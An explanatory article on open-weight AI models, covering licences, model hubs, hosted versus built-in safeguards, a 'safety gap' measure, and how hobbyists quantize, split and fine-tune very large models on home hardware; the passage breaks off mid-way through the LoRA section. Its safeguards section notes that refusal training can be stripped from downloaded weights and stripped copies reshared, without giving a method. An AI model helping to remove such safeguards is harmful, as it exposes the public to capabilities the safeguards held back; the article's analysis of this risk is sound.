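# Open-weight AI models in private hands: how individuals run and change them, and what becomes of their safeguards

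## What it means to publish a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone may download, run and alter. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or an approved host controls, and people use it over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. Large companies that now publish the weights of capable models include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon in the United States. Private individuals and small groups download the weights, fit them onto hardware they own or rent, retrain them for their own purposes and often publish the result. The original developer usually sees none of this, which explains much of the appeal of open weights and of the worry about them.

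### Weights, and what a download contains

A language model works by arithmetic. A program splits the user's text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines these numbers with a second, fixed set, called the weights, by multiplying and adding through many layers. The result is a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them in tiny steps until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and which requests it refuses.

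The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts in its *Open Source AI Definition*: the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the parameters, and the inference code that carries out the calculation. The parameters are the expensive part because they come from training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

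Someone who uses a hosted model receives none of these parts. They send text and get text back, and the company can log the request, filter the reply, swap the model for a newer one or close the account. Bengio and colleagues describe several degrees of access. Some companies offer only an app. Others let a customer's own software send requests, and a few let customers fine-tune the model. In fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the company does the extra training on its own servers, where the weights remain.

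Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives files that consist almost entirely of numbers. Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. Amazon offers its Ergo model in three versions that store each weight with roughly 4, 8 or 16 bits. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the smallest version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors and the largest needs sixteen.

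Once a person has downloaded the files, they can run the model without an account or an internet connection, and nobody else sees their prompts. The copy keeps working even if the developer withdraws the model, goes bankrupt or discovers a dangerous flaw. A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it.

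Downloaded weights come with a licence. Amazon's allows people to run, modify and redistribute Ergo, including commercially, subject to an acceptable use policy. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to a person running the model at home. Amazon's use policy formally applies to home users of Ergo, but Amazon cannot see the machine on which a private copy runs.

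### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call all of these models "open source". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which it defines as having public source code, and counts Kimi as both. The Open Source Initiative's definition is much stricter. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms meaningful, it requires developers to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what it calls "data information".

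The definition requires data information to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer does not have to release data that it cannot share, but it must describe that data and list where to obtain any training data that is public or for sale.

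Hardly any prominent release meets this standard. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, so a finding unfavourable to open releases is more believable coming from it. Fuller publication is possible. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

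A model's licence sets out what people may do with the files they download, but it does not show which files the developer withheld. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's survey carry a licence it has approved. It adds that such a licence does not make a model open source under its AI definition.

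The missing training recipe matters little for everyday use, because someone with a computer at home needs only the weights and the inference code to run, shrink or fine-tune a model. Without the recipe, though, a person who wants to know whose writing went into the model, or whether the developer really removed dangerous material before training, mostly has to take the developer's word for it. The Open Source Initiative argues that a developer's early choices therefore become defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

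### From the developer to the person at home

Developers usually distribute a model's files by uploading them to a model hub, a website for publishing and downloading models. Hugging Face, by far the most important hub, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to the company's own review, Hugging Face (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A hub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle to casual misusers, but deletion does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

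Once a model's weights are published, other people repackage them. A volunteer may quantize a model within days of its release, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the files fit a smaller machine with some loss of quality, and then upload the result as a new model. Others fine-tune a model or merge two into one. All of these new versions are called derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and identified the people who make derivatives as a new layer in the model economy. According to Hugging Face, independent or unaffiliated developers supplied 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, so the figures are an imperfect measure of how many people use the models. They do show that ordinary users often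 run a stranger's adaptation of the developer's original.

A company that rents out computing may also be involved. It can rent out a bare machine, onto which the customer loads whatever weights they like, or it can run the model itself and charge by the token. Amazon Web Services does the latter through Bedrock, which serves its own Ergo alongside models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). A person who pays for Ergo on Bedrock is using an open-weight model but is, for practical purposes, in the same position as someone using a closed one, because the weights are on somebody else's server.

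Hobbyists are at the end of the chain. The term usually means people who run or alter models at home, unpaid, for interest or private use, on a personal computer or a machine rented by the hour. "Independent" is a broader term that includes freelance programmers, students, volunteer collectives and small organisations outside the large AI companies. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The boundary is loose, and a hobbyist whose quantized files are downloaded a million times has become part of the supply chain, even if unpaid.

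Nearly all of these people start from weights that somebody else trained, because they cannot afford a large training run. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. The models people download also tend to be far smaller than those in the news. In 2025 the median download had 406 million parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

### Hosted and built-in safeguards

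Developers protect their models against misuse in two places, and publication affects each differently.

Hosted safeguards run on the provider's servers, outside the model itself. The provider can screen requests for signs of attack, filter harmful material out of replies, keep logs, and ban customers. According to CBS News, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported their accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its protections. These measures work only if the provider can see what its customers do. A downloaded copy runs without the provider's involvement, so it has none of these safeguards unless the person running it adds them.

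Most developers, of both open and closed models, train their models to steer away from subjects such as weapons and drug synthesis. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, along with the model's grammar and general knowledge, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. But they can also change the weights, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that built-in safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

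Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards in an open-weight model are gone and "effectively meaningless". He is right about hosted safeguards, but the claim goes too far for built-in ones, which still work on anyone who leaves the files unaltered. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to alter them. But one capable person can strip the safeguards and upload the result, and others can then download the altered model without needing that skill.

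Safeguards around the same weights can thus range from strong to minimal, depending on where the model runs. Even a company that hosts a model may choose to see little of how it is used. Amazon promises not to store prompts or outputs when Ergo runs on Bedrock, and gives its own operators no access, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Businesses want that privacy. Automatic filters can still work under these terms, but hardly anyone could review a suspicious conversation afterwards.

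### The safety gap and the capability lag

Arguments about open weights lean on two measurements that are easy to mix up. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model stripped of them. If D is a model's score on a test of, say, biochemical or hacking skill, then

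safety gap = D (safeguards removed) − D (safeguards intact).

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

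The safety gap is the difference, in points on a test, between a model's scores with and without its safeguards, while the capability lag is the time, in days or months, by which one model trails another. Either can be large while the other is small. An old model far behind the frontier may have a wide safety gap because its developer trained it to refuse many requests, and a new model may have no gap. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also scores low with its safeguards removed. The gap is close to zero if the model never learned anything dangerous, since removing its refusals then exposes nothing dangerous. It is also zero if the developer released the model without safeguards, because the intact version already answers every question.

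An open model's lag in general ability may differ from its lag in a dangerous one. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The model matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general index. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, it scored 74.7 to Fable's 83.0, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

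The capability lag is roughly how long the public can reach a closed model's newest abilities only through a provider's hosted safeguards. Once open models catch up, anyone with the hardware can run a model with those abilities, and only its built-in safeguards restrict their use. The safety gap measures how much those safeguards had been holding back.

### The leading models in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, is the strongest open-weight model according to Raschka, and Amazon Ergo, released on December 1, is the strongest from the United States. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the closed models, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra close behind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable's lead on one widely used index disappears when it runs below its most expensive setting. Both open-weight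 leaders are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, and Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. All the weights must still be stored, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. IT之家 considers it almost impossible to run the model on a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

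## How a very large model is made to run on a home computer

To run a model, a home computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights and must read them fast enough to produce text at a bearable pace. The largest open-weight models, in the form their developers use, require at least ten times the memory and reading speed of an ordinary computer. Hobbyists close most of that gap by storing each weight in fewer bits and choosing models that use only a few of their weights at a time. They close some of the rest by spreading the weights over several kinds of memory or several machines.

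### Memory and bandwidth

The memory that a model's weights fill is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits. Graphics cards for home use have between 8 and 32 GB of their own memory. *I tried to organize the state of local LLMs* (Mori Shige, 2026) assumes 4-bit weights and matches a 24 GB card with a model of about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card with one of about 35 billion. Larger models need a computer with "unified" memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. Apple's MacBook Pro and Nvidia's small desktop computer, the DGX Spark, both offer 128 GB of unified memory.

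Once the weights fit, the pace usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the processor has to fetch all the weights that take part in the calculation. It does very little arithmetic with each one, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. This gives an upper limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

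The limit applies when the model writes. When it reads a prompt, the whole text is available from the start, so the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to hundreds of tokens. Reading speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the machine calculates, and a computer may read quickly but write slowly, or the reverse.

Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how well the limit predicts real speeds. It is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a 4-bit copy reads about 40 GB per token. This is slightly more than the formula's 35 GB because practical 4-bit formats carry some extra data. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip has a bandwidth of 546 GB per second, so the ceiling is just under 14 tokens per second (546 ÷ 40). The article reports actual speeds of 8 to 12 tokens per second, or about 350 to 550 words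 a minute. That is comfortable for reading a reply but slow for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

On a DGX Spark, with a bandwidth of 273 GB per second, the same calculation gives a maximum of 7 tokens per second. Mori Shige got "a few" tokens per second from a dense 70-billion-parameter model on that machine. The model fit easily in its memory, so adding more memory of the same speed would not have helped.

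### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization eases both constraints because smaller weights take up less space and are faster to fetch. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

Quantization programs reduce the rounding error from using only those 16 values by dividing the weights into small blocks and storing a scaling factor for each block. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7 and the format allows whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program sets the scale to 0.1 and stores a weight of 0.32 as 3, which the computer later reads back as 0.3. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and 0.32 would round to zero. Small blocks limit how many other weights one unusually large weight can affect, but they take up more space. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit to each weight, so a "4-bit"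 file uses 4.5 bits per weight.

Rounding each weight separately to two or three bits loses too much precision, so some programs compress weights in groups. WASTE, an experimental program for running oversized models, replaces each group of eight weights with the closest match from a table of 256 patterns. It then does the same for the remaining error, and again for the error left after that. Each match is stored as an 8-bit number, so a group of eight weights uses 24 bits, or 3 bits per weight, as users explain in a discussion on the Hugging Face page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*.

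A program can also store some parts of a model in more bits than others. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model from April 2026, has 284 billion parameters and would need 568 GB at 16 bits, but DeepSeek published most of the weights in a 4-bit format and the rest in 8 bits. *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* offers a practically lossless conversion of about 157 GB, which is still too large for any laptop. The programmer known as antirez then made a much smaller file for 128 GB machines, using a recipe that nsd12 reproduces in *deepseek-v4-gguf*. Antirez cut most of the model to roughly 2 bits but left the parts that every token passes through at 8 bits or more. The heavily compressed parts are "experts", each of which handles only a fraction of tokens, so damage to any one affects less of the text.

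An exact copy of this file, hosted by andreaborio as *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 Q2 Imatrix*, is 86.7 GB. People often give the size as 80.8 GB, but that figure is in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes. The file averages 2.44 bits for each of the model's 284 billion parameters. It fits in the memory of a 128 GB laptop, leaving more than 40 GB for the operating system and the conversation.

### What quantization costs in quality

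Some recent models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3, were released with most of their weights already reduced from 16 bits to 4. A person who downloads one of them at that size runs the same weights as the company that hosts it, so this first reduction loses no quality by comparison.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a third-party 4-bit version of a dense model loses 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. The best laptop-sized models reached 46 and 47 on the index in May 2026. The estimate is a rule of thumb, because the index covers only full-precision versions on hosted services. The article predicts a somewhat larger loss for the 2-bit DeepSeek file. If so, the file may do no better than Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model from Alibaba that takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits. Qwen3.6 27B scored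 one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash when both were run at full precision.

*deepseek v4 gguf*, another page on Hugging Face, has direct measurements of the 2-bit file. A user took 100 passages (2,289 tokens) written by DeepSeek's official service and checked how well the compressed model predicted them. Its average error corresponds to giving each official token a probability of about 69%. When the compressed model generated its own text, its first token matched the official one in 63 of the 100 cases, and its output matched the official text for about six tokens on average before diverging. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, because there are many good ways to begin an answer. But the test shows that a 2-bit copy behaves noticeably differently from the official model, whose benchmark scores its users are likely to quote.

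WASTE reports an average error of 19.4% in the weights of Kimi K3's experts after compression to 3 bits, compared with 15.2% at 4 bits. These figures are useful for comparing formats, but they do not directly predict how many answers will be wrong, because many small errors cancel out when the model adds up thousands of terms.

Hobbyists still disagree about whether a big model at 2 bits works better than a small one at 8. When one user of Nvidia's developer forum asked why anyone would bother with a big model at 2 bits, another was "quite sure" it would do better but wished for more benchmarks of quantized models. The answer probably varies by task and model, and few people publish results for the exact file they run.

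### Mixture of experts

In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores many sub-networks, called experts, for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The other experts still take up memory but are not used for that token. Every token also passes through a common part of the model, which includes the attention mechanism that relates it to earlier text and, in many designs, one or more "shared" experts.

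Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token run much faster on home computers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares Llama 3 70B with gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion per token. On the same M4 Max chip, gpt-oss-120B runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second, about five times as fast as Llama. Mori Shige measured a similar difference on the DGX Spark, where the dense Qwen3.6 27B generated 12 tokens per second and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, with 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, generated 77.

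DeepSeek V4 Flash activates 13 billion parameters per token. In *Fully custom CUDA-native Deepseek 4 Flash optimized for 1x Spark! antirez/ds4*, a post on Nvidia's forum, a user added up the active parts at their actual sizes and found that the computer must read about 8 GB from memory per token. Apple's M5 Max chip, with a bandwidth of 614 GB per second, could therefore in principle generate at most 77 tokens per second. The limit is 28 on a DGX Spark, where the user measured a usable bandwidth of about 225 GB per second. The file's average of 2.44 bits per parameter would give only 4 GB per token, and about 150 tokens per second on the M5 Max. That estimate is too high because the active parameters include all the parts that antirez kept at 8 bits or more.

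The same forum user reported that the Spark reached about 95% of that ceiling, but this is probably a best case because the timings leave out the wait for the first token. Antirez's own program for running the model, DwarfStar, did less well in its published benchmark, generating 18 tokens per second on the Spark and 39 on an M5 Max laptop. The laptop's speed is only half of what its bandwidth would allow, but it is more than three times as fast as an M4 Max runs Llama 3 70B, which has a quarter as many parameters.

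Another technique, speculative decoding, gets around the bandwidth limit by producing more than one token each time the weights are read. A small draft model, or an extra component of the main one, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks these predictions together, as it would process a prompt, and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. For the dense Qwen3.6 27B, Mori Shige measured a rise from 12 to 29 tokens per second. The mixture-of-experts version had a much smaller proportional gain, from 77 to 108. One likely reason is that different tokens use different experts, so checking several tokens at once means reading more weights. DwarfStar's version is experimental and can slow the model down when the text is hard to predict.

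### The memory that a long conversation takes

Besides its weights, a model keeps a key-value cache in memory, which stores the results it has computed for every earlier token in the conversation. The model uses these results to write each new token, and recalculating them every time would be far too slow. In a conventional design, the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and a million tokens can take about 180 GB. At that rate, a 10,000-token conversation takes 1.8 GB, which is easy to fit in memory, but a 200,000-token session on a large programming project takes 36 GB.

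Several recent models shrink the cache by changing how attention works. DeepSeek V4 Flash stores a compressed version. The forum user with the DGX Spark thought a context of up to 200,000 tokens was practical alongside the 2-bit weights. Kimi K3 replaces much of its attention with a mechanism that keeps a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for each token.

Long contexts also slow a model down, because it has to read the cache for each new token. On the M5 Max, DwarfStar's writing speed with DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 39 tokens per second after 2,000 tokens of text to 28 after 65,000. The laptop would have needed around two minutes to read a document of that length before it could write anything. By the end of the same test, the DGX Spark was reading twice as fast as the laptop but writing half as fast, as expected of a machine with more computing power and less bandwidth.

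### Splitting work between graphics card and main memory

An ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card has two separate pools of memory. The card's own memory is very fast but small. An Nvidia RTX 5090 has 32 GB, which it can read at roughly 1,800 GB per second. Main memory is far larger, but a typical desktop reads it at only about 150 GB per second. When a model is too big for the card, the owner has to decide which parts to put in each pool.

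The time to generate each token is then the time spent reading weights from the graphics card's memory plus the time spent reading the rest from main memory. If a model reads 8 GB per token, half from each, the card takes about 2 milliseconds and main memory takes 27, for a total of 29 milliseconds, or about 35 tokens per second. Main memory accounts for almost all of that time, so generation is faster when it holds only the weights that the model seldom reads.

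Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025), from the engineers behind a widely used program for serving models, describes the usual division. The graphics card holds the attention mechanism and the shared experts, which every token uses and which need a lot of arithmetic. The other experts stay in main memory, and the main processor runs them from there, so only intermediate results have to cross the slow connection between the processor and the graphics card.

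Researchers at Tsinghua University and a Chinese chip company have taken the method furthest. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OSDI conference on operating systems, describes their attempt to match the speed of a commercial service. Their targets were to write at least 20 tokens per second and to start answering a long prompt within 30 seconds. Their machine had two AMD server processors, 1.15 TB of main memory and two RTX 5090 cards.

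The system generated 28 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, using 4-bit weights. KTransformers, the best earlier program of this kind, reached 22 on the same machine. With DeepSeek's original 8-bit weights, the new system still generated 21.5 tokens per second, and it ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at 22.4. Much of the gain came from using the available memory bandwidth better. Wang and colleagues calculated that KTransformers had reached only about half of the memory's theoretical bandwidth on its developers' own machine.

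They handled prompts differently. Every expert is likely to be used for many tokens of a long prompt, so the system sends its weights to the graphics card, which calculates much faster than the main processor. It fetches the weights for the next step while the card works on the current one. It processed 1,200 tokens per second with one card and 1,800 with two, which is enough to begin answering a 45,000-token prompt within 30 seconds. The researchers estimate that KTransformers would take about 100 seconds to process 32,000 tokens.

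On two general-knowledge tests, models running on the system scored within 1.2 percentage points of their developers' published results, so splitting the work does little or no harm to quality. The system slows down when people share it. Two simultaneous users got about 16 tokens per second each, because their texts used different experts and the machine had to read both sets. A data centre with thousands of users avoids this problem because many of their requests use the same expert at the same time.

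Other groups are developing methods for cheaper machines. *DALI* (2026) targets home computers with a single graphics card, whose owners cannot afford a complete server with Nvidia's H100 processors, which may cost $200,000 or more. It divides the experts between the graphics card and the main processor as the program runs, according to how much work each expert has at the time. InfoQ's *FreeToken Unlocks Frontier MoE Inference on Consumer Hardware via Dynamic Co-Execution* (2026) describes an open-source program with similar aims, developed by researchers at Berkeley and MIT.

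When even main memory is too small, a program can leave most of the experts on disk and load them as they are needed. DwarfStar keeps the common part of the model in memory, along with as many experts as will fit. With this method, a MacBook with 128 GB of memory ran a 2-bit copy of the Chinese model GLM 5.2, which takes up about 200 GB, at 4.8 tokens per second.

### Linking several machines

A second computer adds memory and, with the right kind of connection, speed. Apple's developer talk *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* explains the two ways to divide a model. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next machine. The machines exchange little data, but each token has to go through them in turn, so the model generates text no faster. In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer, and all of them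 work on the same token at once. Each token then takes less time, provided that the machines can combine their results many times per token without much delay. In Apple's demonstration with Qwen3.6 27B, four Mac Studio desktop computers generated text nearly three times as fast as one.

In DwarfStar's tests on two MacBooks, speed depended heavily on how the model was split between them. With a pipeline, writing slowed from 31 tokens per second on one machine to 25 on two, but reading a long prompt was up to 1.85 times as fast because the machines could work on different parts of it at the same time. With tensor parallelism, the two MacBooks could hold all of GLM 5.2 in memory and wrote 16.8 tokens per second, compared with 4.8 for a single MacBook loading experts from disk.

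The connection between the computers matters just as much. DwarfStar's pipeline generated 25 tokens per second over Thunderbolt 5 (the fast cable connection on recent Macs), 11 over WiFi and fewer than 4 over the internet. In late 2025 Apple added a way for linked Macs to read each other's memory directly, bypassing the usual networking software. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens per second without this feature and 25 with it.

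In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) tested a cluster of four Mac Studios, lent by Apple and priced at just under $40,000 in total. According to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, ran at 22 tokens per second on two of the machines and 28 on all four. DeepSeek V3.1, which fits on one machine, ran at 21 tokens per second on one and 32.5 on four, about one and a half times as fast. Geerling was using pre-release software and had to reboot the cluster repeatedly.

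For a model of that size, heavier quantization can cost less than adding machines. A user of oMLX, a Mac program with a public collection of benchmark results, ran the equally large Kimi K2.6 on a single 512 GB Mac Studio. At 3.3 bits per parameter, the model took up 399 GB and generated 21 tokens per second.

### Kimi K3 at home

Kimi K3 is almost three times larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters that need 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, or 700 GB at 2 bits. Moonshot's 1.56 TB download is too big even for the machine that Wang and colleagues built, but a few enthusiasts have run the model after further compression.

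| Set-up | Bits per parameter | Tokens per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro with 64 GB, experts on disk | about 3 | 0.32–0.34 | one laptop |
| Home server with 768 GB and two RTX 5090 cards | about 2 | about 4 | roughly $24,000 for the memory alone, at mid-2026 prices |
| Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each | about 2.3 | 14.7 | about $64,000 |

WASTE runs K3 on the MacBook. For each token, the router in each layer chooses 16 of 896 experts, and the chosen experts across all layers total about 17 GB at 3 bits per weight. The laptop's disk delivers almost 13 GB per second, so reading them takes 1.3 seconds, which limits any program that reads this much to 0.75 tokens per second. The measured speed was less than half of that, so an answer of 400 tokens would take about twenty minutes. WASTE's developers say this is too slow for conversation and present it as evidence that the complete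 model can run on a laptop at all.

0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports that speed for a home server that splits the work between main memory and graphics cards. The server processed prompts at only 50 to 70 tokens per second, so a long document would take several minutes to process.

Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, did best with four linked Mac Studios. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes the test. Ziskind's 817 GB copy of K3 kept all the experts. The four machines have a combined memory bandwidth of nearly 3,300 GB per second. By WASTE's figures, K3 at 3 bits reads at most about 44 GB per token (27 GB for the common part and 17 GB for the experts), so the cluster could produce at least 74 tokens per second if bandwidth were the only limit. It reached a fifth of that, probably because the machines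 spent much of their time exchanging results. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application that a cloud service running closed models finished in fifteen minutes. MindStudio sells hosted AI tools, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the measured speed makes a gap of roughly that size plausible.

Running K3 as Moonshot released it costs more still. In another discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model, a user recommended sixteen linked DGX Sparks, at a little over $100,000. The same user estimated that renting would take 21 or 22 of Nvidia's H100 processors, while another user suggested 32. These figures are all calculations, and none of the users had run the model this way.

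### Prices and the memory shortage

Demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce in 2026, and the shortage has hit hobbyists harder than most computer buyers because they need so much memory. Small desktop machines with 128 GB of unified memory and an AMD processor cost about $1,500 in early 2026, according to Mori Shige. By July the cheapest cost $1,800 to $2,000, and some sellers asked more than $3,000. Sixteen DGX Sparks for just over $100,000 comes to more than $6,000 each.

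Apple stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio, which Mori Shige also attributes to memory prices. Geerling's cost $11,699 each in December 2025, and Ziskind paid about $16,000. No other desktop offers as much memory at a comparable speed, so people who want to run trillion-parameter models are left with either a server or a larger cluster of smaller computers.

The price of server memory has risen most sharply. When Wang and colleagues argued that their design was affordable, they assumed that memory cost about $3 per gigabyte, or about $3,500 for their machine. In the summer, a user on Moonshot AI's page gave the going rate for new server memory as at least $1,000 for 32 GB. At that price the same memory would cost $36,000, so the paper's claim to low cost no longer holds, although its speed results do.

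The same discussion began with a plan to run K3 on a second-hand server for less than $10,000, at 3 to 6 tokens per second. The user who posted the plan had not built the machine, and other users called the prices impossible. One had found older second-hand memory for about $1,800 per 128 GB. At that price, the 1.5 TB in the plan would cost more than $21,000.

Smaller second-hand machines are a better option. Another participant in that discussion bought retired server parts on the Chinese market, including pre-release samples of Intel processors for $100 to $150 each, and built a two-processor server with 256 GB of memory for about $2,200. It runs the 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at around 15 tokens per second, or more than 30 with two old RTX 3090 graphics cards added. That is close to the speed of a new MacBook Pro, but the builder had to rewrite parts of the software to reach it.

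The shortage has pushed up the price of old graphics cards too. Mori Shige found used RTX 4090s selling for more than new RTX 5080s, which belong to a later generation but have less memory. Osman (2026) says in *The Desktop Frontier* that the RTX 3090, a card from 2020, now sells for more than it did when new. Osman, who runs a company that helps people run models on their own hardware, owns eight of these cards. It once took all eight to load Llama 2 70B, but Osman says they could now run about fifteen agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in parallel on a newer and more capable model with 27 billion parameters.

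## How independent developers adapt and train models

A person who can run an open-weight model at home can often retrain it there too. Independent developers convert published weights for other hardware, fine-tune them for a particular purpose, merge several versions, or train a small model on a large one's answers. Any of these can cost less than a graphics card. Training a capable model from random weights costs far more. A few small companies have organised such training over the internet, but their largest model performs about as well as a good one from 2023.

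### Repackaging a new release

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. The model received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise the site had recorded, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. The model's size probably helped, since a 4-bit copy fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

The first derivatives of an open-weight model are usually quantized conversions, often in GGUF, the file format read by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. Making them takes disk space and a few hours of computing but no training.

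Model developers leave most conversion work to other people. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models counted in Hugging Face's summer survey, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary. Other people then build on the conversions. Unsloth, which publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models, was the site's third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, according to the same survey as quoted by Constellation Research.

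### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Unlike conversion, which is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, fine-tuning is meant to change it. A group of Welsh speakers might want a model that writes natural Welsh, a vet might want one that turns rough notes into a standard clinical record, and a game designer might want one that stays in character as a medieval innkeeper. Each would collect prompts paired with good answers, perhaps a few hundred for the innkeeper and many thousands for Welsh. The training program runs the model on each prompt, calculates the probability the model gave each token of the good answer, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely.

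Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which indicates how to change it), and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB, although its weights take up only 16 GB.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of that expense. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a grid of weights, W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

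adapted weights = W + BA.

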